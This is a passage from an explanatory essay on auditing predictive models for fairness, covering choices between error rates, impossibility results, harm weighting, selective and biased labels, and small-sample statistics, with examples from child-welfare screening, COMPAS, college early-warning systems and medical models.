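Amsterdam matched its error to its action most closely, perhaps because it knew what would happen after a flag. An investigation burdens the person investigated, so the city was right to count false positives. Its decision to divide them by the whole group is more questionable. The city was concerned about people investigated without due cause. Only applicants with nothing to investigate face that risk, and the false-positive rate measures it. Dividing by the whole group measures how heavily unjustified investigations fall on a community, which is a reasonable but different concern.

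The X-ray researchers gave a sound reason for comparing missed disease, but it assumed that a model would be used to decide who sees a clinician first, and no hospital had yet used one that way. If a radiologist instead reads every image promptly and uses the model only as a second opinion, the radiologist may catch what the model misses, and false alarms could do more harm by sending healthy patients for further tests. A hospital planning to use the model as a second opinion could not rely on these studies' choice of error.

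The psychiatric researchers measured both errors instead of choosing one, which suits a model whose flags could lead to either support or restraint. A hospital that adopts the model must still decide what staff will do with a flag before it can tell which gap in error rates matters more.

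## Tasks in which both errors do harm

Child-protection hotlines in the United States take more than 4 million calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and staff have to decide which to investigate. If they dismiss a call about a child who is in danger, the child can suffer for longer and, in extreme cases, die, according to *Sibyl* (2021), a study of call screeners who use a risk model. If they investigate a family that has done nothing wrong, an investigator visits the home, questions teachers and relatives, and may start a process that ends with a court taking the child away.

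An auditor can't use the punitive/assistive rule to choose which error rate to compare for a child-welfare investigation, because the investigation burdens the parents and may also rescue the child. The auditor also can't split the investigation into a helpful action and a harmful one, because a single visit has both effects.

### Allegheny County's screening tool

The best-studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, introduced in August 2016 by Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. The county's official description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls it the first of its kind in child welfare. The tool uses county records on everyone in a household to predict whether a court would remove the child within two years if the county investigated. The worker screening the call sees a score from 1 to 20. For most referrals that score above 17, the county investigates unless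 a supervisor overrules it. State law requires an investigation of every abuse allegation, so the tool mainly affects calls about neglect.

Critics have focused on how often the tool flags Black families. The ACLU of Florida, part of a civil liberties organisation that examined the tool with outside researchers, reports that it could lead to unequal investigation rates for Black and non-Black families. In data on 51,750 children, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) found that 36.9% of Black children and 22.5% of white children scored in the range that triggers an investigation by default. These selection rates can't show whether the tool flags too many Black families, too few white families, or neither.

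In *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) tested a close copy of a screening tool that some of them had built. They used 14,417 records of children whose cases the county had investigated. With the top 25% of scores flagged, the tool's recall was 54% and its false-positive rate was 20%. The best replacement model had a recall of 61% and a false-positive rate of 19%. False-positive rates were significantly higher for mixed-race children than for other groups. The researchers left open which trade-offs between groups were worth making. They also found that supervisors overruled nearly one in four of the default investigations, so the tool's error rates differ from those of the county's final screening decisions.

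In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) measured the errors in the county's actual decisions before and after it adopted the tool. Their data cover 79,725 referrals, mostly about neglect. They counted a miss when the county screened out a referral and a child on it entered foster care within six months. They counted false alarms in two ways, because an investigation can help a family even if no child enters care.

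| Share of all referrals | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screened out, then a child entered care | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no child entered care | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, no allegation substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

The paper labels these figures false-negative and false-positive rates, but their denominator is every referral. Its results for abuse allegations show this. The county investigates all such allegations, so their false-positive rate must be 100%, but the paper reports 94% for white children and 89% for Black children.

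Both errors became rarer in both groups, so nobody has to weigh one against the other to call the overall change an improvement. The gap in misses is another matter. Misses fell by about three per 1,000 referrals in each group, which left the difference between the groups unchanged and raised the ratio from 2.0 to 2.3. (Removals were also roughly twice as common among referrals of Black children. The share of endangered children whom the county missed may therefore have been similar in the two groups.)

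Among the highest-risk referrals, misses fell but investigations that led to no removal became more common. Whether those families were better off depends on how much each error matters. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that they probably were, because a miss leaves a child in a home bad enough to warrant foster care, while an investigation may bring the family useful services. That seems plausible, though two of the three researchers built the tool, and a before-and-after comparison can also pick up the effects of other changes in the county.

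*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere, avoided some of these problems by measuring the harm itself. It found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced children's later hospital stays for conditions associated with maltreatment. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so workers had not simply investigated more families.

### Requiring both error rates to be equal

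If both errors do harm, an obvious response is to require groups to be equal on both. This is equalized odds. With outcome Y, prediction Ŷ and group A as before, it requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both y = 0 and y = 1

The y = 1 case requires equal recall, and the y = 0 case requires equal false-positive rates.

When a model works better for one group, meeting equalized odds can require making it less accurate for that group. Suppose that at a false-positive rate of 10%, a model correctly flags 80% of the people with the outcome in one group and 70% in the other. To equalise recall without raising false positives, the operator has to give up some correct flags in the first group. Hardt and colleagues' original method does this by changing some of the model's predictions at random.

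The requirement also does not limit how high the two rates can be. A screening tool would satisfy it even if, in every group, it flagged 60% of harmless families and missed 60% of endangered children.

### Why precision can't be equal as well

A caseworker who relies on a model's flags may want them to be equally reliable for every group, which means equal precision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a model cannot have both equal precision and equalized odds when base rates differ between groups, except in trivial cases.

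The proof rearranges the earlier formula for true positives divided by false positives. That ratio is also precision ÷ (1 − precision). Solving for the false-positive rate, with p for the base rate, gives

false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If two groups have the same precision and the same recall, everything on the right is equal except p. With both set at 70%, the counts for 1,000 people in each group are:

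| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

The operator can choose which rate to let differ between the groups. Lowering the higher false-positive rate to 12.9% while keeping precision at 70% would cut that group's recall to 30%, so the model would miss 350 people instead of 150. With a better model for that group, the operator could reach 12.9% and keep recall at 70%, but precision would rise to 84%, making a flag more reliable for that group than for the other.

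On ProPublica's counts, COMPAS's false-positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times its rate for white defendants. By the same identity, that ratio is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 0.85 from COMPAS's slightly higher precision for Black defendants, and 1.38 from its much higher recall for them. If precision and recall had been equal for the two groups, the ratio would still have been 1.63.

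### How large the gaps have to be

Chouldechova's result proves that some gap must exist but doesn't establish a minimum size. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, derives a minimum under two assumptions. The first is that a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in both groups, and higher scores correspond to higher chances. The second is that as scores rise, people from the group with the higher base rate become steadily more common relative to the other group.

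Under those assumptions, any single threshold gives the group with the higher base rate a higher false-positive rate and a lower false-negative rate. (The example with 70% recall in both groups would therefore need separate thresholds, or scores that meant different things.) At least one of the following must also hold:

- The ratio of the false-negative rates is at least the ratio of the base rates.
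- The ratio of the false-positive rates is at least the ratio of the shares without the outcome.

With base rates of 50% and 30%, either the false-negative rates differ by a factor of at least 1.67 (50 ÷ 30), or the false-positive rates differ by a factor of at least 1.4 (70 ÷ 50). Both factors fall outside the 0.8 to 1.25 band that some audit software uses. An audit that applied the band to both error rates would fail any such model at any threshold where the model makes both kinds of error.

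Camp found that the COMPAS scores roughly fit the assumptions. For these scores, the minimum ratios are 1.31 for false negatives and 1.25 for false positives, and the actual ratios were 1.71 and 1.91. The minimums only rule out smaller gaps, so subtracting them from the actual ratios does not show how much of the gap the tool caused. Camp also warns against using these results to set an expected range. Whether gaps that follow from base rates are unfair is a separate question.

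### Weighting errors by harm

An auditor can add up the errors, giving more weight to the more harmful kind, instead of requiring the groups to be equal on every measure. For the two groups whose total error rates were both 12%, the auditor could first count a miss as five times as harmful as a false alarm, then count a false alarm as five times as harmful as a miss.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
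|---|---|---|
| Misses | 40 | 100 |
| False alarms | 80 | 20 |
| Harm units if a miss counts five times | 280 | 520 |
| Harm units if a false alarm counts five times | 440 | 200 |

Group B is worse off under one set of weights and group A under the other. The two groups' total harm is equal only if the two errors are weighted as equally harmful, as they are in a total error rate.

People can often agree more easily on whether the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm is above or below a break-even point than on its exact value. The break-even point is the difference in false alarms divided by the difference in misses. Here that is 60 ÷ 60, or 1, so group B is worse off if a miss does more harm than a false alarm. If one group has more errors of both kinds, as Black children did in Allegheny County, there is no break-even point, and that group is worse off whatever the weights are.

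A threshold already implies a weight. Suppose a miss does w times as much harm as a false alarm, and a person has probability q of having the outcome. Leaving them unflagged risks w × q units of harm, and flagging them risks 1 − q. The two are equal when q = 1 ÷ (1 + w). With w at 5, the operator should flag anyone whose risk is above 17%. With a false alarm counting five times as much as a miss, the cut-off is 83%. An auditor can run the formula backwards. An agency that flags people at a 10% risk is treating a miss as nine times as harmful as a false alarm, whether or not anyone there has ever discussed it. (The scores have to be accurate probabilities for this to work.)

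Adding up the harms from both errors is misleading when the errors hurt different people. Chouldechova cites estimates that in predicting reoffending, a miss does between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. In the COMPAS data, Black and white defendants come out equally badly off if a miss is given about 1.7 times the weight of a false alarm. Any weight in the published range would therefore make white defendants the worse-off group, because COMPAS missed a larger share of them. But when a flag leads to detention, the harm from a miss falls on victims, so a weight that includes that harm can't show which group of defendants the tool treats worse.

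Chouldechova measures harm only among people who would not reoffend. If everyone flagged receives the same extra penalty, the average difference in penalty between groups of these people is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false-positive rates. For example, if a COMPAS flag added ten months to a sentence, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two months more, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend.

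### Who sets the weights

In child protection, a parent and a child may want the two errors weighted in opposite ways, and neither usually gets to choose. The developers choose the outcome the model predicts, and they and the agency set the cut-off. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* treats such design choices in the Allegheny tool as policy decisions. The redesign described in the 2018 audit would have triggered default investigations for the top 25% of scores instead of the top 15%. That change would have meant more needless investigations but fewer missed children, so it was a decision about how to weight the two errors.

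Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *FairnessLab*, built an audit tool that makes people state such choices openly. It asks six questions:

1. How much does the decision-maker gain or lose from each possible result?
2. How much do the people subject to the decision gain or lose?
3. Which groups should the audit compare?
4. Which people within those groups can demand equal consideration?
5. Should the aim be equality, or something else, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible?
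6. How far should fairness give way when it conflicts with the decision-maker's goals?

The software then calculates each group's average benefit or harm. The familiar error rates are special cases of this average. For example, if a false positive counts as one unit of harm, every other result counts as zero, and only people without the outcome are included, each group's average harm is its false-positive rate.

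The second question also covers correct decisions, which harm weights usually leave out. A warranted investigation is still an ordeal for the family, and a defendant who is rightly detained still loses their liberty. An auditor who counts every detention as a loss, and treats every defendant as having a claim to avoid it, is comparing selection rates, the proportion of each group that is detained.

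Hertweck and colleagues tried the tool on COMPAS and found decision rules that were less biased and more efficient than the existing decisions. This result depends on their answers to the six questions, so someone with different values could get a different result, but they could see which answer they disagreed with. The researchers also say that setting a separate threshold for each group would not make COMPAS fair, given the racism they see in the wider justice system.

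Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose a compromise between weighting the errors and requiring equal error rates across groups. The developer minimises the weighted sum of errors but keeps the groups' false-negative rates within a small distance of each other. Wu and colleagues suggest 5% as a practical limit, although their example applies it to predicted reoffending rates rather than false-negative rates. Allowing a small gap makes a solution easier to find than requiring exact equality, and can leave the model more accurate.

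A correction can substantially reduce disparities in error rates without making the rates exactly equal. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) adjusted a model that predicts whether returning children in care to their families will succeed. At one of the model's thresholds, the adjustment cut the widest gap in false-positive rates between four racial groups from 13.4 percentage points to 4.2, and the widest gap in false-negative rates from 6.5 points to 5.9.

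The proposal by Wu and colleagues has two weaknesses as an audit standard. It limits gaps in false-negative rates but not in false-positive rates, and a five-point gap can be large when rates are low, as with 1% and 6%. Their credit-card example also shows how easy it is to prioritise the wrong error. They give false positives more than ten times the weight of false negatives, but then propose minimising only false negatives.

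### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

Colleges use early-warning systems to find students who may not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them. A missed student may drop out without anyone noticing. A needless flag takes an adviser's time, and a student who is doing well may take it to mean that the college expects them to fail.

McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six methods that colleges could use to make such a system fairer. Colleges often buy these systems and can't change the model inside, so the researchers chose methods that adjust its answers from outside. They built their own model from 168,550 first-semester records at an Ontario college and tested the adjustments on 42,138 of them. The model's positive class is "will succeed", so a false positive is a struggling student whom it misses. These are the results for three of the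 adjustments:

| Adjustment and group | Struggling students missed, before | After | Successful students wrongly flagged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias scores, women | 56.1% | 83.7% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Bias scores, men | 40.6% | 73.4% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Bias mitigation, international students | 56.3% | 77.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Bias mitigation, domestic students | 43.8% | 43.8% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
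| Equal flagging, international students | 56.3% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal flagging, domestic students | 43.8% | 16.4% | 7.9% | 37.1% |

The bias-scores method reverses predictions that seem to depend too much on a student's group. It was used to pursue equal opportunity between men and women, measured among students who succeed, and it cut the gap in wrongful flags from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. The gap in missed students also narrowed, from 15.5 points to 10.3, so a college that checked equalized odds would have seen both parts improve. But the method narrowed these gaps by flagging hardly anyone, which left far more struggling students of both sexes without help.

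Weighting the errors by harm reveals a problem that the gaps in error rates do not show. The published rates imply that for every 1,000 women, the adjustment prevented about 25 needless flags of successful students but caused the model to miss about 60 more struggling students. For men, the figures were 44 and 101. The adjustment would have reduced total harm only if a needless flag did more than twice as much harm as a missed student.

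The bias-mitigation method went wrong in another way, by treating the smaller group as disadvantaged and a prediction of success as a benefit. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often, and a programme that offers help does not contact students who are predicted to succeed. The method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students who went unnoticed rose to 77%.

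Setting a separate threshold for each group, so that the model flagged about half of all students, matched the groups' flagging rates most closely and found far more of the struggling students. But at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have had about 100 students to contact, which is too many for the flags to be of much use.

McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on a college's dashboard converge while the burden of errors stays the same or gets worse. Their model is a stand-in for a commercial one, so the exact rates may not apply to the commercial model. The college's records also count students who transfer or who withdraw for lack of money as failures, and an adviser may not be able to help either group. But the bias-scores result does not depend on an unusual model. It is a case of levelling down, which an auditor will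 notice only by comparing each group's rates before and after.

### Why an audit should report the second rate

An auditor should report both error rates, even with a good reason to put one first. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) audited a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their test set had 250 images with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex. They then retrained the model to reduce the differences between men and women.

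| | Men, original | Women, original | Men, retrained | Women, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia missed, out of 250 | 45 | 50 | 35 | 49 |
| False alarms, out of 250 | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |

An auditor who compared rates of missed disease, as the earlier X-ray studies did, would find a gap of two percentage points in the original model and probably pass the model. But the gap in false alarms was seven points, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary scans, antibiotics or hospital admission.

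After retraining, the gap in false alarms fell to about 2.5 points and the gap in misses grew to 5.6, so an auditor who checked only one error would judge the retraining a success or a failure depending on which one they chose. Women had slightly fewer errors of both kinds. Men had ten fewer misses and eight more false alarms. The gap in misses grew because the model got better at finding pneumonia in men.

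The test set was small enough for chance to matter. Haupt and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 14.5 points for the original gap in false alarms. The interval for the original gap in misses runs from 4.9 points in women's favour to 9 points in men's, so a substantial gap in misses is also possible.

False alarms would also make up a larger share of errors in a hospital where fewer patients have pneumonia than in the test set, where half the images showed it. If 10% of patients had pneumonia and the original model's error rates stayed the same, it would miss 20 cases per 1,000 women and 18 per 1,000 men, and raise about 263 false alarms for the women and 198 for the men. An audit that reported only missed cases would show the women's two extra misses but not their 65 extra false alarms.

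## Whether the chosen rate can be measured

An auditor can report both error rates only if someone has recorded the outcome for everyone the model scored, and often nobody has. A welfare fraud office investigates the applicants it suspects and never learns whether the others were honest. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because whether they are recorded depends on the decision made about each person.

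### Outcomes recorded for only some people

The rates an auditor can calculate depend on whether the organisation learns the truth about the people it flags or about everyone else.

| | Fraud office that investigates everyone flagged | Lender that refuses everyone flagged as likely to default |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes known for | People flagged | People not flagged |
| False discovery rate | Yes | No |
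| False omission rate | No | Yes |
| False-positive rate | No | No |
| False-negative rate | No | No |

(If the lender's model predicts repayment instead, the available rate is called the false discovery rate, but the number is the same.)

Investigation and refusal are both punitive, so the auditor would want the false-positive rate in both cases, but neither organisation can calculate it. The fraud office knows how many honest people it investigated but not how many applied. The lender knows how many of its borrowers repaid, but not how many of the people it turned away would have done so.

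Audit software will still calculate every rate from whatever records it receives. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure a disparity only among the people accepted. In the fraud office's records, everyone with a known outcome was flagged, so the software would report both recall and the false-positive rate as 100%, and most auditors would notice. The problem is harder to spot when an older process chose whom to check, as in the first tests of Amsterdam's Smart Check on past investigations. All four cells of the confusion matrix then contain people, but only those the older process picked. An auditor can catch this by counting how many flagged and unflagged people in each group have a recorded outcome.

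The missing outcomes may be the ones that matter most. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail. If the detained defendants would not have reoffended, accuracy figures based only on released defendants make a model look better than it is.

### What bounds and random checks can recover

An auditor who can't calculate a rate may still be able to show that it lies within a certain range. Suppose the fraud office receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups.

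| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 100 | 200 |
| Fraud found | 40 | 80 |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate, lowest possible | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| False-positive rate, highest possible | 10% | 20% |
| False-negative rate, possible range | 0% to 90% | 0% to 80% |

The lowest false-positive rates are for the case where none of the uninvestigated applicants committed fraud. The highest are for the case where fraud was as common among them as among the people investigated, which would mean the model's flags were no better than chance. If the model does at least as well as chance in each group, group B has the higher false-positive rate, even though the false discovery rates are equal. The false-negative rates could be almost anything.

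*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives bounds of this kind for recall, the false-positive rate and other measures. It narrows them by using what is known about each person and limiting how far unrecorded outcomes may differ from recorded ones. The auditor has to defend that limit because the data can't confirm it. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) makes the most cautious assumption, that the unseen outcomes could take any value. It uses Dutch census data to test how far this could undermine a finding that groups were equal on each of the four rates in the first table.

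Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes instead. They train a model on accepted applicants, use it to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, and treat the predictions as actual outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this method, called reject inference, and points out that comparing error rates using selective labels requires a further assumption. Reject inference assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as accepted ones with the same records. This assumption fails if loan officers refused people for good reasons that they didn't write down.

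Random checks don't require that assumption. If the fraud office investigated 100 of the 900 unflagged applicants in group A, chosen at random, and found 5 cases of fraud, the auditor could estimate that the model had missed about 45 cases among the 900.

| Group A | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cases missed | 45 | 15 to 102 |
| False-negative rate | 53% | 27% to 72% |
| False-positive rate | 6.6% | 6.3% to 7.0% |

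A hundred checks are enough to estimate the false-positive rate closely, because most unflagged applicants are honest whether the model missed 15 cases or 102. Estimating the false-negative rate as closely would take many more checks.

The checks also do some harm, since in this example the office would investigate 95 honest people whom it had no reason to suspect. A lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses. A court can hardly release people at random if it believes they are dangerous. But where courts assign cases to judges at random, the more lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have detained, and those defendants' outcomes provide part of the missing data.

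### When the action changes the outcome

Even complete records can mislead an auditor if the action taken on a prediction prevented the predicted outcome. Suppose a support programme flags 100 people, 70 of whom would be rearrested without help, and prevents 20 of those rearrests. The auditor would count those 20 people as false positives, along with the 30 who would not have been rearrested even without help, and would calculate a false discovery rate of 50% instead of 30%. If the help worked for one group and not for another, the auditor would find a gap in false discovery rates between groups that the model had predicted equally well.

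A fall in rearrests among flagged people soon after a programme starts, with no similar fall among everyone else, suggests that this is happening. The auditor can then test the model on records from before the programme began. If the programme has too few places for everyone flagged, the agency can also allocate places by lottery, and the outcomes of those who miss out show what would have happened to the others without help.

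An agency may want to know whether its help reaches the people who would benefit from it. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, call these people responders and define recall as the share of responders who receive the help. They prove that even a randomised trial generally can't reveal this rate, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without help.

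Suppose a trial of job training finds that 50% of trainees get jobs, compared with 30% of people without training. The training might have helped 20% of people and harmed nobody, or helped 35% and harmed 15%, perhaps by keeping them out of the job market for too long. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, but the denominator of recall is different in each.

If the training never costs anyone a job, the problem goes away. The share of responders is then just the average effect, and

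recall = (average effect among people selected × share selected) ÷ average effect in the whole group

If the programme selects 40% of a group, and training raises employment by 30 percentage points among those selected and 20 points in the group as a whole, recall is 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2, or 60%. No data can confirm that the training never harms anyone, so Kallus and Zhou also calculate bounds that allow for different amounts of harm. They applied the method to a field experiment on job training in France. Assuming no harm seems a reasonable starting point for most forms of extra help, but it would be a poor one for a child-welfare investigation.

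### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Records of arrests and spending depend on what police and hospitals do, as well as on what people do or need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses "label bias" to mean a systematic difference between the outcome that matters and the one in the data. For example, courts are concerned with new offences but have records of arrests, and health programmes look for medical need but insurers record costs.

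In the best-known case, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

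The model predicted healthcare costs, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of costs and health and reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

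An audit of the original model's cost predictions might have found nothing wrong. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. To see how a biased label can hide a gap, suppose each of two groups has 1,000 patients, 200 of them seriously ill, and only seriously ill patients who received treatment have high costs.

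| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill | 200 | 200 |
| Seriously ill and high-cost | 200 | 120 |
| Flagged, all of them high-cost | 160 | 96 |
| False-negative rate for high cost | 20% | 20% |
| False-negative rate for serious illness | 20% | 52% |

The model flags 80% of high-cost patients in each group, so an auditor who used costs as the outcome would report equal recall. But 80 seriously ill patients in group B never had high costs, so that audit would not count them as missed. More data of the same kind would make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer.

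Arrest records can distort the false-positive rate too. If police catch a smaller share of offenders in one group, more of that group's apparent false positives are people who offended but were not caught. The recorded false-positive rate could then exceed the true rate by a different amount in each group.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when labels are biased, adding information to a model can make it worse. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person probably committed fewer offences. A model that includes neighbourhood will still give them a higher score, because they are more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood therefore improves predictions of arrest, but it worsens predictions of crime if neighbourhood has little to do with offending itself. The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony cases from a large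 US county, but they had to simulate who reoffended because no one had recorded it.

An auditor should therefore suspect any label that exists only because someone else made a decision, such as a police officer making an arrest. Sometimes the auditor can check the label against an independent measure. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to estimate how often people were speeding, and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after allowing for differences in speeding. Obermeyer and colleagues could use diagnoses and laboratory results. Without such a measure, the auditor can recalculate the rates under several assumptions about the missing offences or illnesses and report whether the conclusion changes.

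The label is much easier to fix before anyone builds the model. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its target can certify an unequal policy. They want auditors to name and justify each stand-in for the real goal.

Sometimes auditors choose a stand-in for the true outcome themselves because the true outcome takes too long to observe. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) audited two models at Stanford that predict death within a year. Hospitals use them to decide which patients to offer a conversation about the care they want near the end of life. The researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one year, or two years in primary care, and counted a "no" as the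 outcome.

That saved a great deal of time, but in earlier studies, answers to this question identified anywhere from 12% to 93% of the patients who died. One of the models performed worse for Hispanic men. The researchers thought it had probably underestimated their risk, but they could not be certain that the clinicians hadn't overestimated it. Clinicians could also see the other model's flags, and one clinician sometimes looked at a flag before answering, which would make that model appear more accurate.

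### Too few people with the outcome

A false-negative rate depends only on people who have the outcome, so a large dataset can provide very little evidence about it. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, 12 of whom have the outcome, and the model misses 6. The false-negative rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 75% by the Wilson method, or 21% to 79% by the more cautious Clopper-Pearson method. If the model wrongly flags 10% of the other 988 people, the interval for the false-positive rate is only about 8% to 12%.

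If the model misses 3 of 12 people in a second group, its false-negative rate is 25% for that group and 50% for the first. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time, but an auditor who reported only the percentages would seem to have found a serious disparity.

Rare outcomes make this much worse. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) tested models on 755,322 outpatient visits at a Massachusetts health system. Only 1,141 visits, or 0.15%, were followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. The primary-care test set had 3,698 visits by Black patients but only one Black patient with an attempt, and the mental-health test set had twelve Black patients with an attempt.

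With one patient, recall can only be 0% or 100%. The model the researchers chose for primary care found 44% of attempts overall. If it worked as well for Black patients as for everyone else, it would still have had a 56% chance of missing that one patient, which would make recall 0%. Josselyn and colleagues acknowledged how small these numbers were but still applied the four-fifths rule and described the results as unfair to Black patients. The models may well be unfair to Black patients, but the primary-care data can't show that they are.

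Lu and colleagues handled small numbers better in the Stanford audits by reporting the counts behind each rate. Among cancer inpatients, one model flagged 28 of the 105 whom clinicians considered likely to die within a year, a recall of 27%. It flagged 2 of the 22 Hispanic patients in that group, and none of the 13 Hispanic men. The researchers treated any rate based on fewer than 10 patients as inconclusive.

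Their confidence intervals were less helpful. They used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the audit's data and measures how much the result varies. If the model found none of the 13 men, every sample also has a recall of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. For the 22 Hispanic patients, the lower end of the interval was −5%, which is impossible. An auditor needs another method when an interval has no width or extends below 0% or above 100%.

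Lu and colleagues say they would use Clopper-Pearson intervals for small samples in future. For their results these are:

| | Flagged | Recall | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients | 2 of 22 | 9% | 1% to 29% |
| Hispanic men | 0 of 13 | 0% | 0% to 25% |

The first interval includes the overall recall of 27%, and the second narrowly excludes it. The result is a good reason to collect more data before using the model, but it isn't strong evidence of a gap. The intervals may also be too narrow, because a patient who returned to hospital could appear in the data more than once.

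Auditors can best deal with small numbers before the audit. To measure a false-negative rate to within about 10 points, an auditor needs roughly 100 people with the outcome in each group. At the suicide study's rate of 0.15%, that means about 64,000 visits per group. Lu and colleagues calculated a sample size in advance, but they based it on measuring how well predictions matched outcomes across all patients, which required only 19 cancer patients. Collecting more labels might not have taken much more time, since each audit took 115 person-hours on average and clinicians spent only about nine of those answering the question and recording their answers. If there are no more patients to ask about, the auditor can combine data from several years or hospitals, or report the interval and leave the question open.

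### Testing many subgroups

Looking at sex or ethnicity alone would have missed the result for Hispanic men. But an auditor who tests enough combinations of traits will find gaps that are due to chance. With 58 subgroups and the usual 5% significance level, about three tests would show a significant gap even if the model treated every group identically.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer two ways to deal with this. Their first method lets an auditor certify that a model performs acceptably in every group:

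1. Calculate how far each group's error rate is from a target, such as the average for everyone.
2. Draw a random sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, and recalculate all the gaps.
3. Record the largest change in any group's gap, after scaling the changes so that erratic results from tiny groups don't dominate.
4. Repeat many times, and find the value that the largest change stays below in 95% of the samples.
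5. Use that value to set a margin of error for every group, with wider margins for smaller groups.

Because the margins allow for the worst group in each sample, there is about a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct at once. An auditor can therefore pick the worst result from the whole list without invalidating it. However, the guarantee holds only for large samples, and the bounds for very small groups may be too wide to be useful.

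The second method flags groups that the model treats badly. It allows some mistakes but limits the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. Statisticians call this share the false discovery rate, and it is the same idea as the rate for people, applied to groups. Cherian and Candès used the method on COMPAS data for 6,781 people, divided into 58 subgroups by race, gender and age. They looked for groups whose false-positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%.

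They chose a looser standard for the second method because they consider it worse to certify an unfair model than to raise a false alarm about a fair one. That is reasonable for a first look at a model, but an auditor about to accuse a company of discrimination might take the opposite view. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has separate procedures for these two situations. One controls the risk of wrongly declaring a violation, and the others are more sensitive and suit screening. In each, the auditor decides beforehand how large a gap is tolerable.

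Controlling false alarms does nothing for an audit that is too small to find real gaps. Roy and colleagues examined this problem in the tests of their KAISEN procedure, using synthetic data on 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, such as income and race. The results describe how the procedure behaves and are not evidence about real patients. For each characteristic they estimated the smallest gap that an audit would have an 80% chance of detecting:

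smallest detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

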